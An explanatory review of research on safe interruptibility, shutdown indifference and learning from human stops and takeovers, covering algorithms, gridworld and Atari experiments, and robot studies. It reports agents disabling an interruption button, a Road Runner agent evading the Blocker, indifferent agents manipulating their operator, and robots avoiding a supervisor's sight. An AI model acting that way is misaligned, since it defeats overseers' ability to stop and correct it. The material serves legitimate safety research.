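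Under Q-learning, the target for stepping outside is the better of 1 and 0, so the estimate stays at 1. The robot records that stopping earns nothing, but its estimate for stepping outside is still based on taking the best available action next. Under Sarsa, the target is the value of stopping, so the estimate falls to 0.9. Dry trips raise it again, but over many trips it settles around 0.5. Since this is less than 0.6, the robot learns to stay inside.

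Orseau and Armstrong repair Sarsa by changing one part of its update. When a human interrupts the robot, the modified algorithm, Safe-Sarsa, draws an action from the robot's own policy and uses the estimate for that action instead of the estimate for the action the override imposed. The robot stops in the rain but updates its estimate as though it were about to carry the box.

| Algorithm | Target after a rainy trip | Long-run value of going out | What the robot learns to do |
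|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 1 | 1 | Carry boxes |
| Sarsa | 0 | 0.5 | Stay indoors |
| Safe-Sarsa | 1 | 1 | Carry boxes |

Q-learning ignores the interruption only if the robot records that it stopped. If it records that it tried to carry a box and earned nothing, the estimate for carrying gradually falls to 0.5, and Q-learning also keeps the robot indoors.

Orseau and Armstrong extended their result to an idealised learner that can cope with every deterministic environment a computer could simulate, but needs more computation than any real computer could provide. They didn't know whether all algorithms could be repaired as easily, and were unsure about methods that search directly for a good policy. They also pointed out that a system should anticipate some interruptions. If people switch a robot off at 2 a.m. every night, for example, it should put its work in a safe state first. They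 thought this might require a completely different solution.

### Why deleting interrupted episodes creates a new bias

Orseau and Armstrong warn that deleting every episode in which someone interrupted the robot, and letting it learn from the rest, is likely to introduce a bias of its own. This method does give the right answer in the rain example, because the remaining trips are all dry and earn 1 each, and rain doesn't affect how well the robot carries boxes.

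Suppose a robot can take either of two routes through a warehouse. The main aisle always gives a reward of 1/2. A shortcut leads half the time to a clear bay, where the robot earns 2/3, and half the time to a blocked bay, where it earns nothing. The shortcut is worth 1/3 on average, so the robot should use the main aisle.

Now suppose the overseer interrupts the robot whenever it reaches the blocked bay, and engineers delete those episodes. In every remaining episode with the shortcut, the robot reaches the clear bay. The shortcut appears to be worth 2/3, so the robot switches to it. It then reaches the blocked bay more often, and the overseer has to interrupt it more often.

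Collecting more data doesn't remove this bias. If the overseer interrupts a fraction p of the visits to the blocked bay, the clear bay makes up 1/(2 − p) of the remaining shortcut episodes. The shortcut then appears worth (2/3)/(2 − p), which is more than 1/2 when p is above 2/3.

Deletion does no harm in the rain example because the interruptions are unrelated to the quality of the robot's work. But a competent overseer is more likely to step in when something is going wrong. Deleting those episodes removes failures from the robot's experience, which can make it more confident in the plans she keeps stopping. Q-learning avoids this mistake because it keeps the interrupted episodes, so the robot can still learn that the shortcut often leads to a blocked bay.

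### When the reward function is wrong

The robot in the rain example should carry boxes, and it keeps doing so because it learns nothing from the interruptions. But this helps only if the reward function is correct, as Orseau and Armstrong assume.

Suppose instead that the robot crushes half the boxes it picks up, and its supervisor stops it whenever she sees a box starting to give way. The reward function counts the boxes that arrive, whatever their condition, so a crushed box would also earn 1. The robot's experience is the same as in the rain example. Carrying earns 1, stopping earns 0, and a human stops it on half its trips. Q-learning again assigns going outside a value of 1, and the robot will crush boxes whenever nobody is there to stop it.

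The guarantee covers every possible rule for when to interrupt, so it applies equally to these cases. It protects the robot from a misleading pattern in the weather, but it also prevents the robot from learning anything from the supervisor's objection.

Ordinary Sarsa would keep this robot indoors and so save the boxes, but the robot would have learned only that going out often leads to an interruption, not that crushing boxes is bad. If it found a route out of the supervisor's sight, it would get more reward by taking that route and crushing boxes there. To learn what the supervisor wanted, an algorithm would need some way to revise the reward function.

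Ignoring why it was interrupted can also protect a system from people who misuse interruptions. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) points out that a malicious operator could use interruptions to teach a system dangerous behaviour. A safely interruptible system would resist learning such behaviour from interruptions.

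### Early tests and extensions

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) tested these ideas on small maps of square cells, in which an agent moves one cell at a time. In one map, the agent has to go through a narrow corridor to reach a goal worth 50 points, and it loses a point with each step. A cell in the corridor interrupts the agent half the time and holds it there until the episode ends. The agent can take a longer path to step on a button that disables the interruption.

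Leike and colleagues trained two algorithms for a million steps each, with 20 random starting points, and discarded the worst quarter of the runs. A2C, an on-policy algorithm, learned to disable the interruption. Rainbow, an off-policy algorithm descended from Q-learning, ignored it, as Orseau and Armstrong's theory predicted. But the researchers first had to alter Rainbow so that it learned from the action the override had imposed. The original version learned from the action the agent had proposed, the same error that would keep the Q-learning robot indoors.

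Another of their gridworlds shows a disadvantage of off-policy learning. The agent can collect gold worth 50 points, and on the way it can drink a flask of whisky worth 5. The whisky makes it move at random 90% of the time, so it takes much longer to reach the gold. Rainbow learned to drink the whisky, while a version with Sarsa's update rule learned to avoid it. An off-policy algorithm learns what the best policy would be if the agent could follow it. A human overriding the agent's actions therefore doesn't change what it learns, but neither does the agent's inability to carry out its plan after drinking the whisky.

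El Mhamdi and colleagues showed that the problem becomes harder when several systems learn together. They imagine two self-driving cars on a narrow road, with Adam in the front car and Bob in the one behind. Adam sometimes takes control and brakes, which slows both cars, but he doesn't brake when Bob's car is very close because he fears a collision. Bob's car therefore learns to follow too closely, even though it loses some reward. Adam's brake still works, but he no longer dares to use it, even when the road is snowy. A safely interruptible algorithm in each car wouldn't prevent this, because each car also learns from how interruptions change the other's behaviour.

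With several learners, there may be no single best policy for the system to converge to. El Mhamdi and colleagues therefore proposed a different standard, dynamic safe interruptibility. It requires that agents can still explore every situation and action, and that interruptions don't affect how an agent updates its estimates after a given experience. They found realistic conditions that achieve this when every agent can see what all the others do, but those conditions aren't enough when agents see only their own actions.

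But if such agents can detect interruptions, designers can meet the standard by removing selected observations. The researchers proved that the remaining observations have the same transition probabilities as experience without interruptions. Deleting the blocked-bay episodes had destroyed this property.

Langlois and Everitt studied overrides more generally in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (2021), analysing what common learning algorithms converge to when the action a system carries out can differ from the one its policy chose. Some algorithms ignored the changes completely, while others learned, to varying degrees, to avoid changes that reduced their reward. A designer who chooses a learning algorithm therefore also chooses, perhaps unknowingly, how the system will respond to being overridden.

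### Preferences only between runs of the same length

Elliott Thornley, the philosopher whose theorem Thorstad disputes, has proposed training agents to have preferences only between runs of the same length. Such an agent prefers a ten-step run in which it collects three coins to one in which it collects two. But it has no preference between a ten-step run and a four-step run, however many coins each contains. Since a shutdown makes a run shorter, the agent has no reason to give up anything to prevent one.

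Having no preference between runs of different lengths differs from valuing them exactly equally. An agent that valued a long run and a short run equally would prefer the long one if it contained one extra coin, while an agent with no preference between different lengths would still have none. The design therefore doesn't need a compensating term that balances the two outcomes precisely.

Thornley and colleagues tested a training method for this in *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice* (2024). Their agents moved around gridworlds where they could collect coins and press a button to delay their own shutdown. The training reduced an agent's reward if it kept choosing runs of the same length. The agents learned to choose randomly between shorter and longer runs, and they still collected coins effectively in each.

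Such an agent would learn nothing from a stop about whether its coins were worth collecting. Its neutrality could also make it less useful, since an agent that doesn't prefer a long and productive run may settle for a short one in which it achieves little.

### No motive to protect the button or inform the overseer

An agent that doesn't try to avoid being stopped may still neglect what makes stopping it possible. In the off-switch game, the robot keeps its switch working because the overseer's decision is valuable to it. An indifferent agent has no such motive. Carey and Everitt point out that it need not preserve equipment it would use only during a shutdown, make sure it receives the right instruction, or avoid building other agents that can't be stopped.

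Soares and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that writes software for heavy machinery on a building site. Suppose the agent can finish the software quickly, for a U_N of 10, but the machines won't respond to the shutdown button. Or it can take slightly longer, for a U_N of 9.9, and make the machines stop safely when the button is pressed. Suppose that once the button is pressed, U_S is −1,000 if the machines keep running and 0 if they stop.

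The compensating term cancels the U_S of −1,000. For the quick version, f is 10 − (−1,000) = 1,010, so the agent ends up with 10 even if someone presses the button and the machines keep running. For the careful version, it ends up with 9.9. The agent therefore chooses the quick version, and would do so however bad the consequences were under U_S. Soares and colleagues thought this would be harder to fix than the problem with the coin, because it comes from the way the compensating term balances the two cases.

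Causal indifference does better here. It adds the two utilities without cancelling either, so the quick version scores 10 − 1,000 = −990 and the careful version scores 9.9. The agent makes the machines obey the button because it prepares for both a press and no press.

Neither kind of indifference gives the agent a reason to keep its overseer well informed. Carey and Everitt call a human vigilant if she asks for a shutdown whenever she would expect shutdown to be better than letting the agent continue. They prove that both kinds of indifference can produce agents that shut down when they should, but only under several conditions. One is that the indifferent agent's behaviour leaves the human vigilant, which indifference can't guarantee.

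The paper also gives an example in which this condition fails. An agent can manipulate its operator before she decides whether to shut it down, and doing so increases its reward for the normal task. The operator is equally likely to prefer that the agent shut down or continue. She always asks for what she prefers unless the agent manipulates her, in which case she may fail to ask for a shutdown she needs, which reduces her utility by 4 units.

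Both kinds of indifferent agent manipulate her and then obey whatever instruction she gives. Her average utility is −1/4, whereas an immediate shutdown would have given her 0. Indifference removes the agent's motive to mislead her to avoid a shutdown, but the agent may still mislead her for some other benefit.

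## What does it cost when a system can be stopped but does not learn from it?

When a system learns nothing from being stopped, its overseer has to catch the same fault every time it appears, and every fault she misses does its full damage. For example, a warehouse robot might do 100 jobs and grip a glass crate too tightly in 10 of them. The overseer catches this mistake 90% of the time and stops the robot. Each stop is a loss of 1 in time, and each mistake she misses is a loss of 20 in broken glass.

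A faulty job then costs 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 20 = 2.9 on average. If the robot learns nothing, the 10 faulty jobs cost 29, of which 9 comes from stops and 20 from breakages. If the robot corrects the fault after its first stop, it does 1/0.9, or about 1.1, faulty jobs on average, so the expected cost is about 3.2.

More generally, let n be the number of faulty jobs, p the probability that the overseer catches each one, and c = p + 20(1 − p) the average cost of a faulty job:

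Cost without learning = n × c

Cost with learning ≈ c / p

The second formula is accurate as long as the overseer is almost certain to catch the fault at least once. The first formula's result is np times the second's, where np is the number of times she would have to stop a robot that never learned. Here np is nine, so learning reduces the loss from the fault to about a ninth.

### When the gap grows, closes or reverses

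| Situation | Cost without learning | Cost with learning |
|---|---|---|
| 10 faulty jobs, overseer catches 90% | 29 | 3.2 |
| Overseer catches only 50% | 105 | 21 |
| Overseer tires, and her catch rate falls from 90% to 45% | 72 | 3.4 |
| Only 1 faulty job | 2.9 | 2.9 |
| 10 faulty jobs, plus a mistaken stop that affects 30 useful jobs | 30 | 34 |

The gap is much larger when the overseer gets tired. In the third row, her chance of catching the fault drops by 5 percentage points with each faulty job. This more than doubles the cost with the robot that never learns, but hardly affects the cost with the robot that learns, because it usually needs her only while she is still fresh.

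Learning saves nothing if the fault occurs only once. It also saves nothing if the 10 faulty jobs contain 10 unrelated faults, because a stop for one of them doesn't help with the rest. Both robots then cost 29.

The last row adds a stop that the robot misinterprets. The overseer halts the robot while it is carrying a long crate, because a colleague has stepped into the aisle, and the robot concludes that it shouldn't carry long crates. If 30 more long crates arrive and moving each is worth 1, the robot that learns from stops loses 30 units of useful work, and its total loss is then larger than that of the robot that learns nothing. The two losses are equal at about 26 crates.

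The robot could guard against accidental stops by waiting for a second stop before it gives up a task. This raises the expected cost of the real fault from 3.2 to 6.4. But if accidental stops happen on 1% of useful jobs, it also cuts the chance that the robot wrongly gives up a task within 30 jobs from 26% to under 4%. Without some such protection, a mistake can last a long time, because a robot that avoids long crates never gives the overseer a chance to let one through.

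### Blocking catastrophes in Atari games

In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) tested whether a reinforcement learner could master a video game without ever doing something its overseer had ruled out. They chose one outcome in each of three Atari games to count as a catastrophe: moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen in Pong, shooting the agent's own defensive barriers in Space Invaders, and dying on the first level in Road Runner.

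For about four and a half hours, a human overseer watched every frame of a slowed-down game. Whenever the agent was about to cause a catastrophe, the overseer substituted a safe action, and the agent received a penalty instead of its usual reward. The researchers then trained a neural network, the Blocker, to imitate these decisions. The Blocker replaced actions and imposed penalties for the remaining 12 to 24 hours of training, which ran at full speed.

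The agents caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game without oversight. When the human and then the Blocker oversaw them, they caused none in Pong or Space Invaders and still played well. In Road Runner, the death rate fell from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame.

The researchers also tried the penalty without the blocking. In Pong, they set the penalty higher than the best score the agent could achieve in a game, so the agent could never gain more from a catastrophe than it lost. It learned to avoid most catastrophes but never stopped causing them entirely.

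In *Q&A with William Saunders* (2020), Saunders illustrates the problem using a car that learns to avoid running people over. All its new experience then consists of trips on which it hits nobody. As it keeps training on them, it gradually forgets that hitting people is bad, until it hits someone again and has to relearn it. Researchers call this loss of earlier learning catastrophic forgetting.

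Saunders and colleagues checked this explanation with the Pong agent that had a Blocker. After mastering the game, it still attempted a catastrophe about once in 80 episodes. When they stopped it from learning further, the rate fell to about once in 300. When they also made it always choose its preferred action, instead of sometimes acting at random, the attempts stopped. Removing the randomness alone had not helped. The calculation at the start of this section assumes the robot drops its fault for good, but an agent that keeps training may need the same stop again.

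The Blocker doesn't have this problem because it stays fixed after training. In Pong, it also blocked every catastrophe attempted by several agents it had never seen, including one deliberately trained to seek catastrophes.

### Where the Blocker failed, and what it cost in human time

The Road Runner agent found a way around an early version of the Blocker. Dying at the right moment lets a player repeat part of the first level, where the agent scored more points than on the second. The Blocker prevented the usual way of doing this. After 16 million frames, the agent learned to run along the top of the screen to the corner and wait there for the Coyote to kill it. The Blocker probably failed to prevent this because it looked too different from the training examples. The death rate rose almost to the level of an agent with no oversight.

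The researchers then spent 20 minutes correcting mistaken labels among the 20,000 frames they had used to train the Blocker. Retraining it on the corrected labels cut the death rate by a factor of 20, so a few errors in the record of human stops had caused most of the remaining deaths.

Saunders and colleagues also worked out how much human time the method needs:

Human time = time per decision × observations per catastrophe × catastrophes needed for training

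In Pong, the overseer took 0.8 seconds per observation, the agent attempted a catastrophe once in every 166 observations, and the Blocker needed 120 examples, so collecting them took about 4.4 hours. But once the agent had learned to avoid catastrophes, it attempted one only about once in 100,000 observations, and collecting 120 examples would take about 110 days. For Montezuma's Revenge, a game with many rooms and ledges to fall from, the estimate was at least a year.

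Catching each mistake therefore takes the least human time while the agent is still making many of them. In a short account of the same project, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2018) estimated that watching a Space Invaders agent through its whole training would have taken 125 hours, compared with 4 hours of labelling to train the Blocker.

An agent that learns quickly from stops can also leave its overseer with fewer examples to correct. After the overseer blocked the Space Invaders agent from shooting the left barrier, the agent stayed to the left of that barrier, where it had learned it would not be penalized. It did not go under the other two barriers for many episodes, so the overseer could not show that shooting those was wrong too. Saunders and colleagues estimated that waiting for the agent to go there would have taken 70 hours. They avoided the wait by starting some episodes with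 the agent in the middle or on the right.

### What an agent learns from blocking alone

Saunders and colleagues always combined blocking with a penalty, as did an earlier method in *Agent-Agnostic Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2017). Their results therefore don't show what an agent learns if someone blocks its actions and gives it no other feedback. Research on shields comes closer to showing this. A shield is a program that checks each action an agent proposes against a safety rule and replaces any that would break it.

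*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) describes two ways to update the agent after the shield replaces an unsafe action. The agent can assign a punishment to the unsafe action, and so learn that it is unsafe without ever carrying it out. Or it can give the unsafe action the reward that the safe replacement earned. If the replacement earns 1, the unsafe action also appears to be worth 1, and the agent may keep proposing it indefinitely. This does no harm while the shield is working, and the agent "never has to learn to avoid unsafe actions".

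Orseau and Armstrong's Q-learning robot avoids the false credit by recording the action it actually carried out. But a record of only the safe action contains no information about the action the override prevented.

*Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) tested how agents behave without the shield. The agents played a game in which they ate apples and had to avoid collisions. After every 10,000 training steps, the researchers ran 1,000 games with the shield off. Agents that had received no feedback about blocked actions had failed to learn the safety rule. Other agents had received a penalty of 100 for each blocked action, and those trained with a strict shield broke the rule much less often in these games.

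The strict shield also had a drawback, because it blocked any action with more than a 1% chance of leading to a collision and so kept the agents from apples even when the risk was slight. *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects* (2022) points out that even a less cautious shield can block good actions if it has to learn which actions are unsafe and gets some of them wrong.

An overseer who blocks a robot's actions without teaching it anything can't safely leave. In the glass-crate example, she keeps the cost of the 10 faulty jobs down to 29 by watching all 100 jobs. Without her, the 10 faults would do their full damage, at a total cost of 200.

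### Working out the objection from the moment of the stop

Tennenholtz, Merlis and colleagues (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Terminator*, tried to infer what people objected to from the moments at which they stopped an agent. They imagined a passenger whose discomfort builds up during a car journey until she ends it. Each thing the car does has a cost to her, c, which the car can't see. If C is the total cost so far, the probability that she ends the journey at a given step is:

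P(stop) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(C − b)))

The number b represents her patience. If b is 4 and each sudden lane change adds 1 to her annoyance, the probability that she ends the journey is about 2% before the first lane change, 50% after the fourth and 88% after the sixth. If she ends it just after the sixth, a simple penalty would fall mainly on that one, though each of the first five annoyed her just as much.

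The agent looks for the costs that best explain when she stopped it and when she didn't, so it also learns from the many uneventful moments in a journey. Tennenholtz and colleagues proved that the error in its estimate for each action in each situation shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of times it has tried that action there.

The practical version, TermPG, uses three neural networks to estimate the costs and relies on the lowest estimate, which encourages exploration. It also gives less weight to future rewards when it predicts that the passenger will stop it before it receives them.

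They tested it in a driving game on a five-lane road, where the agent earned points for overtaking. In one experiment, a simulated passenger disliked coins that lay on the road, but the agent could learn this only from when she ended the journey. In the other, five people watched recorded drives and stopped them a total of 512 times in cases of "continual discomfort", a term the researchers deliberately left vague. The researchers then trained a model to predict these stops and used it as the passenger. The table gives the average reward over five runs.

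| What the agent did about being stopped | Coins | Human passengers |
|---|---|---|
| Ignored it | 5.3 | 4.9 |
| Took a fixed penalty for each stop | 5.9 | 7.4 |
| Inferred the hidden costs | 8.7 | 8.3 |
| Inferred the costs and subtracted them from its reward | 6.0 | 11.8 |

Ignoring the stops gave the lowest score in both columns. An agent that remembered its recent history but didn't estimate the costs did no better. With the human data, inferring the costs scored 8.3 and taking a fixed penalty scored 7.4, a difference smaller than the variation between runs. The fourth method has a clearer advantage on that data, but it did much worse than the third in the coin experiment. Tennenholtz and colleagues found the same inconsistency in four simple arcade games and recommended tuning these penalties for each task.

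The scores measure the reward the agent collected, so they mainly show that it stayed on the road longer. Basic TermPG avoids coins only because they end the journey, and it would have no reason to avoid them if nobody could stop it.

### Robots that learn from takeovers

People who supervise robots often take the controls, fix the problem and hand control back, rather than only stopping the robot. An article on Robohub describes a robot that is about to spill a drink when someone grabs its arm. Most robots treat the grab as a disturbance, so once the person lets go, they "simply resume their original behavior" and spill the drink.

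A robot can learn from a takeover by copying what the person did during it. HG-DAgger, a method from 2018, does this and discards the rest of the recording. But a robot that only copies rescues learns to recover from trouble without learning to avoid it. *Expert Intervention Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) therefore adds "implicit feedback", which treats the robot's actions as probably good enough while the overseer leaves it alone and the steps just before she takes over as probably bad.

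They tested this on a one-tenth-scale car that had to learn to turn a corner. The method trains a function that scores each action in each situation, and it marked the last 15 steps before each takeover as bad. The car learned to turn without hitting anything after 311 steps of human driving. A car that only imitated complete demonstrations still couldn't do it after 1,680 steps. HG-DAgger needed only 223, but its car swerved from side to side. By the researchers' measure, its steering was about 60% jerkier, because it had learned mostly from abrupt human corrections.

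Spencer and colleagues also proved that, under certain conditions, a robot can learn a near-optimal policy from emergency stops alone, with no demonstration of what to do instead. In simulation, the robot learned more slowly when the overseer stepped in too readily, because it visited fewer kinds of situation, and it learned very little when the overseer hardly ever stepped in. When the overseer judged similar situations inconsistently, the robot stopped improving, however much data it collected.

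In *RLIF*, Luo, Dong and colleagues (2023) dropped the assumption that the person is good at the task. They give the example of a safety driver who slams on the brakes just before a collision. A car that copied her would learn to brake hard at the last moment, when it should learn not to get so close. Their method gives the robot a reward of −1 for the step just before a takeover and 0 for every other step. The robot learns to avoid whatever tends to lead to a takeover, whether or not the person's actions were good.

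In simulation, the overseer usually stepped in when her action would have been clearly better than the robot's. On a scale where 100 is the score of a very good controller, RLIF averaged 78 and HG-DAgger 54 in a task where a robotic hand had to turn a pen. RLIF's average fell to 35 when the overseer instead stepped in at random. In a task where a two-legged robot had to walk, RLIF averaged 104 and HG-DAgger 37, and random timing lowered RLIF's average to 67. Much of what the robot learned in these two tasks therefore came from the timing of the takeovers. The effect was smaller in a third task, with a hopping robot, where random timing lowered RLIF's average from 109 to 91.

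Luo and colleagues then had a person supervise a real robot arm. The arm learned to fit a peg into a hole with 1.5 mm of tolerance, succeeding every time after six rounds of practice that took 20 minutes in total. It also learned to unfold a cloth, succeeding 95% of the time after seven rounds.

### Takeover experiments in 2025 and 2026

More recent studies use harder tasks, and robots still gain a great deal from takeovers. *Recova* (2026) trained a robot on data collected as it worked, including takeovers and demonstrations. Its average success rate rose from 23.8% to 77.5% on tasks such as stacking rings and packing a pencil box. When the robot could also use a set of recovery skills, the rate rose to 87.5%.

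One task in *Recova* had a robot draw a mahjong tile. People had to take over in seven of eight attempts in the first round and in none of the seven attempts in the fourth and last round. If the robot had learned nothing and kept failing at its original rate, they would have had to take over in about six of those last seven attempts.

*AutoIntervene* (2026) tested on seven tasks whether robots improve more by learning from takeovers or from additional full demonstrations. After two rounds, the robots that learned from takeovers did better on average. The most successful version used software to decide when to switch control between the robot and the operator. It raised average success by 49.1 percentage points and needed about 74% less recorded control time than the extra demonstrations. Operators who chose when to switch sometimes kept control too long and recorded actions that the robot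 could already do.

Other researchers have tried to reduce the number of takeovers that a robot needs. A common baseline is HIL-SERL, which stores each takeover both as a demonstration and as part of the robot's own experience, according to *UniIntervene++* (2026). *UniIntervene* (2026) adds a software agent that does some of the intervening. In tests on a real robot arm with five tasks, including inserting a computer memory module and folding a towel, it increased average success by 8.6% and cut human interventions by 57% compared with HIL-SERL. *How to Learn from What a Human Would Avoid?* (2026) also measures the burden on the overseer, as the share of the robot's recent steps that a person controlled.

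Because a takeover also shows the robot what to do next, these success rates probably overstate what it could learn from a stop button alone. But people don't always show it a better action. In *Q-OIL* (2026), eight people supervised a simulated robot as it learned three tasks. They tended to take over when its progress stalled, which suggests they were good at noticing trouble. Depending on the person and the task, though, their action was better than the robot's in only 52% to 70% of corrections, so at the lower end, a robot that copied every correction would have made things worse almost as often as better.

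*Q-OIL* therefore treats corrections as soft guidance that the robot can depart from. *ROVE* (2026) likewise assumes that takeovers vary in quality when people control complex humanoid robots, and *Human-in-the-loop Online Rejection Sampling for Robotic Manipulation* (2025) tries to keep poor corrections out of the training data. All three reduce the risk that a robot gives up useful work because of a single mistaken stop, as in the long-crate example.

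### Stops in language-model agents

A language-model agent uses a language model to plan a task and carry it out with software tools, for instance by editing files or sending emails. The model's weights, the numbers it acquires in training, normally stay fixed while people use it. Its information about the current task comes from its context, the text it processes before each step. If a user interrupts the agent and the software records this in the context, the agent can take the stop into account for the rest of the session. If the next session starts with an empty context, the stop has no effect on that session.

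The cost of a repeated fault then depends on how the jobs are divided among sessions. Suppose the agent avoids the fault for the rest of a session once someone has stopped it. The 10 faulty jobs from the start of this section cost about 3.2 if they are all in one session, about 16 if they are spread over five sessions with two in each, and 29 if each is in its own session, which is the same as if the agent could learn nothing.

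Information about a stop can be missing even within a session. If the user closes the program, the context may not record why the work ended. In a long session, the software may replace older text with a summary that leaves out the interruption.

Developers can make a stop affect later sessions by having the software save a note about it and add that note to the agent's context. The note helps only if the software retrieves it at the right time and the agent follows it. If this works 80% of the time, then 10 faulty jobs in 10 separate sessions cost about 8.4 instead of 29. The note also has to describe the fault well enough that the agent recognises it in a different task. If a user stopped the agent only because she was in a hurry, a note saying she disliked its work would mislead the agent in every later session.

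Developers can also train the model on records of stops, which changes its weights. A lesson from one person's stop can then affect how the model behaves for every user, including people who would have wanted it to continue. Further training can weaken the lesson, as it did for the Pong agent that kept forgetting its penalties.

A separate program can apply the lesson without any change to the model. *Q&A with William Saunders* suggests that a person could review a chatbot's replies and block offensive ones before they reach users, until a program called a Blocker learns to do the same. The Blocker would work in every session, even though the chatbot remembered none of the earlier blocks. But unless developers also trained the chatbot on the blocked replies, it could keep producing offensive replies, and users would see them wherever the Blocker was missing.

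## Can a system tell why it was stopped?

A saved note or a round of retraining can carry a lesson from one stop into later work, but only if it records why somebody stopped the system. A button press doesn't include a reason. Overseers press the same button for many reasons, and each calls for a different response when the system restarts. The table lists seven of these reasons for the warehouse robot.

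| Reason for the press | Example | What the robot should do next |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful action | It is gripping a glass crate too tightly | Handle glass differently, but keep delivering it |
| Wrong goal | Its reward counts every crate it moves, so it moves crates nobody ordered | Wait until someone revises the goal |
| Wrong belief | It thinks an occupied aisle is empty | Correct the belief, then continue |
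| Maintenance | A technician wants to change its battery | Resume the job |
| Change of plan | The customer cancelled the order | Drop this job, but do similar ones as before |
| Test | The overseer is checking that the button works | Resume the job |
| Overseer's mistake | She meant to stop a different robot | Resume the job |

If being stopped teaches the robot nothing about what people want, it restarts with the goal it had before in all seven cases. Restarting unchanged is right after maintenance, a test or a mistaken press, and wastes only one trip after a cancelled order. But the robot will also keep breaking glass and moving crates nobody ordered, and it may drive into the person in the aisle unless it detects her some other way.

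A robot that reads every press as an objection to its last action makes the opposite mistake. It learns to handle glass more gently, but it also learns to avoid whatever it was doing when the technician stopped it to change the battery. It can also learn too little, because if its goal is wrong, it can avoid one action and still pursue the same goal another way. If it only misjudged whether the aisle was empty, it needs better information about the aisle, not a new view of what people want.

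### How much one press reveals

Suppose the robot thinks there is a 10% chance that something is wrong with the way it does a job. Its overseer stops it 90% of the time if something is wrong, and 10% of the time if nothing is, for reasons such as maintenance or a cancelled order. Bayes' rule gives:

P(fault | stop) = (0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 0.09 / 0.18 = 50%

Even though the overseer catches nearly every fault, half of her stops have nothing to do with one.

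Information theory uses bits to measure how much the robot learns from the button. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. The robot starts out 90% sure that nothing is wrong, so its uncertainty is 0.47 bits. A stop lowers its confidence to 50%, which raises its uncertainty to a full bit, while no stop reduces its uncertainty to about 0.1 bits. The average uncertainty after a job is 0.26 bits, so the button supplies 0.47 − 0.26 = 0.21 bits per job.

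The robot also has to work out what the fault is. Suppose a fault could lie in any one of five things: the robot's grip, speed or route, or the crate's contents or length. If all five are equally likely, a stop raises the probability of a fault in each from 2% to only 10%.

Repeating the same job won't separate the features. A second stop on an identical job raises the chance of a fault to 90%, which leaves each feature at 18%, and further stops can't raise any of them above 20%. The robot learns more from jobs that share only some of the features.

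| Stops so far | Nothing wrong | Grip | Speed | Each of the other three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| One, on a job with all five features | 50% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Another, on a job with the same grip and speed only | 19% | 35% | 35% | 4% |
| Another, on a job with the same grip only | 5% | 83% | 9% | 1% |

Three well-chosen jobs are enough to identify the grip as the likely cause of the stops, but to find out, the robot has to keep using a grip that may be harmful. The calculation also assumes that harmless stops are unrelated, but a colleague who stands in the aisle all afternoon could cause all three.

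### When the error came before the stop

Suppose the robot picks up the wrong crate at step 3, but the overseer only reads the label and stops the robot at step 40, while it is driving properly down the correct aisle. Tracing an outcome back to the step that caused it is called credit assignment, and a stop with no explanation gives the robot little help with it.

A reinforcement learner can attach a penalty to the stop and pass it back to earlier steps, shrinking it by the discount factor γ each time. If γ is 0.9, only 2% of the penalty reaches the pickup 37 steps earlier. If γ is 0.99, 69% reaches it, but every harmless step in between receives at least as much. The robot can work out that the mistake was the pickup rather than the driving only by comparing this trip with others on which it drove the same way with the right crate.

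Models of emergency stops differ on whether a stop is evidence about the steps before it or the steps that would have followed. Spencer and colleagues marked the steps just before a takeover as bad. Jeon and colleagues treated pressing the stop button as a choice between halting and continuing, and *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) does the same. On that view, the overseer is objecting to what the robot was about to do.

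*Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) works out how little a robot can learn from a forward-looking stop. Let Φ(ξ) be the total of each feature along a trajectory ξ, and let w be the weight of each feature in the reward function. A stop at time t then implies:

w · (Φ(ξ up to t) − Φ(ξ)) ≥ 0

Everything before t appears in both terms and cancels, so the stop constrains only the value of the remaining steps. The stop gives no information about a mistake that ended before it, unless the same features come up again later in the route.

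The robot would learn more if the overseer compared two complete routes, because the second route can include features that the stopped route lacks. The paper proves that the full set of such comparisons always rules out more reward functions than the full set of stops.

The timing of people's corrections suggests that both directions matter. *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald, 2026) analysed data from 120 people who supervised a robot arm as it tried to put blocks into holes of the right colour. Each person watched 64 attempts and could grab the arm and guide it at any time. They often waited until the attempt was nearly over, when there was little movement left to correct.

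The researchers trained a model to predict whether and when someone would step in. The model was more accurate when it used several features of the arm's motion, such as whether the arm was heading straight for the hole, than when it used only the path's efficiency. Using efficiency alone reflects the usual assumption that humans are noisily rational. Wang and colleagues concluded that people respond to how the robot has moved so far as well as to what it is doing at that moment.

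They also tested whether the timing of an intervention helps identify the hole the person had in mind. It helped when the model was given only where the person grabbed the arm and which way they first moved it. But when the researchers included the latest interventions, timing made the estimates worse. Once the model was given the point where the person let go, timing added nothing, because people usually let go close to the hole. The robot followed preset paths throughout, so the study measures how informative timing is, not how much faster a robot would learn from it.

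### What a push, a takeover or a sentence adds

The simplest way to make a stop clearer is to add a reason code, such as one button for faults and another for everything else. In the earlier example, a bare stop leaves the robot 50% sure of a fault. If the overseer chooses the right button 90% of the time, the fault button raises this to 90% and the other lowers it to 10%. A separate code for each feature could identify the grip immediately. But codes can cover only the reasons their designers thought of, and an overseer in a hurry may press whichever button is closest.

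A push also shows the robot how to improve. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) defines a correction as a change to part of a trajectory that improves it. A person can do this by pushing the robot into place or by specifying a better action. According to *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (2026), several methods treat a push as evidence about the person's reward function. The paper's method also lets people move objects in the scene instead of the robot.

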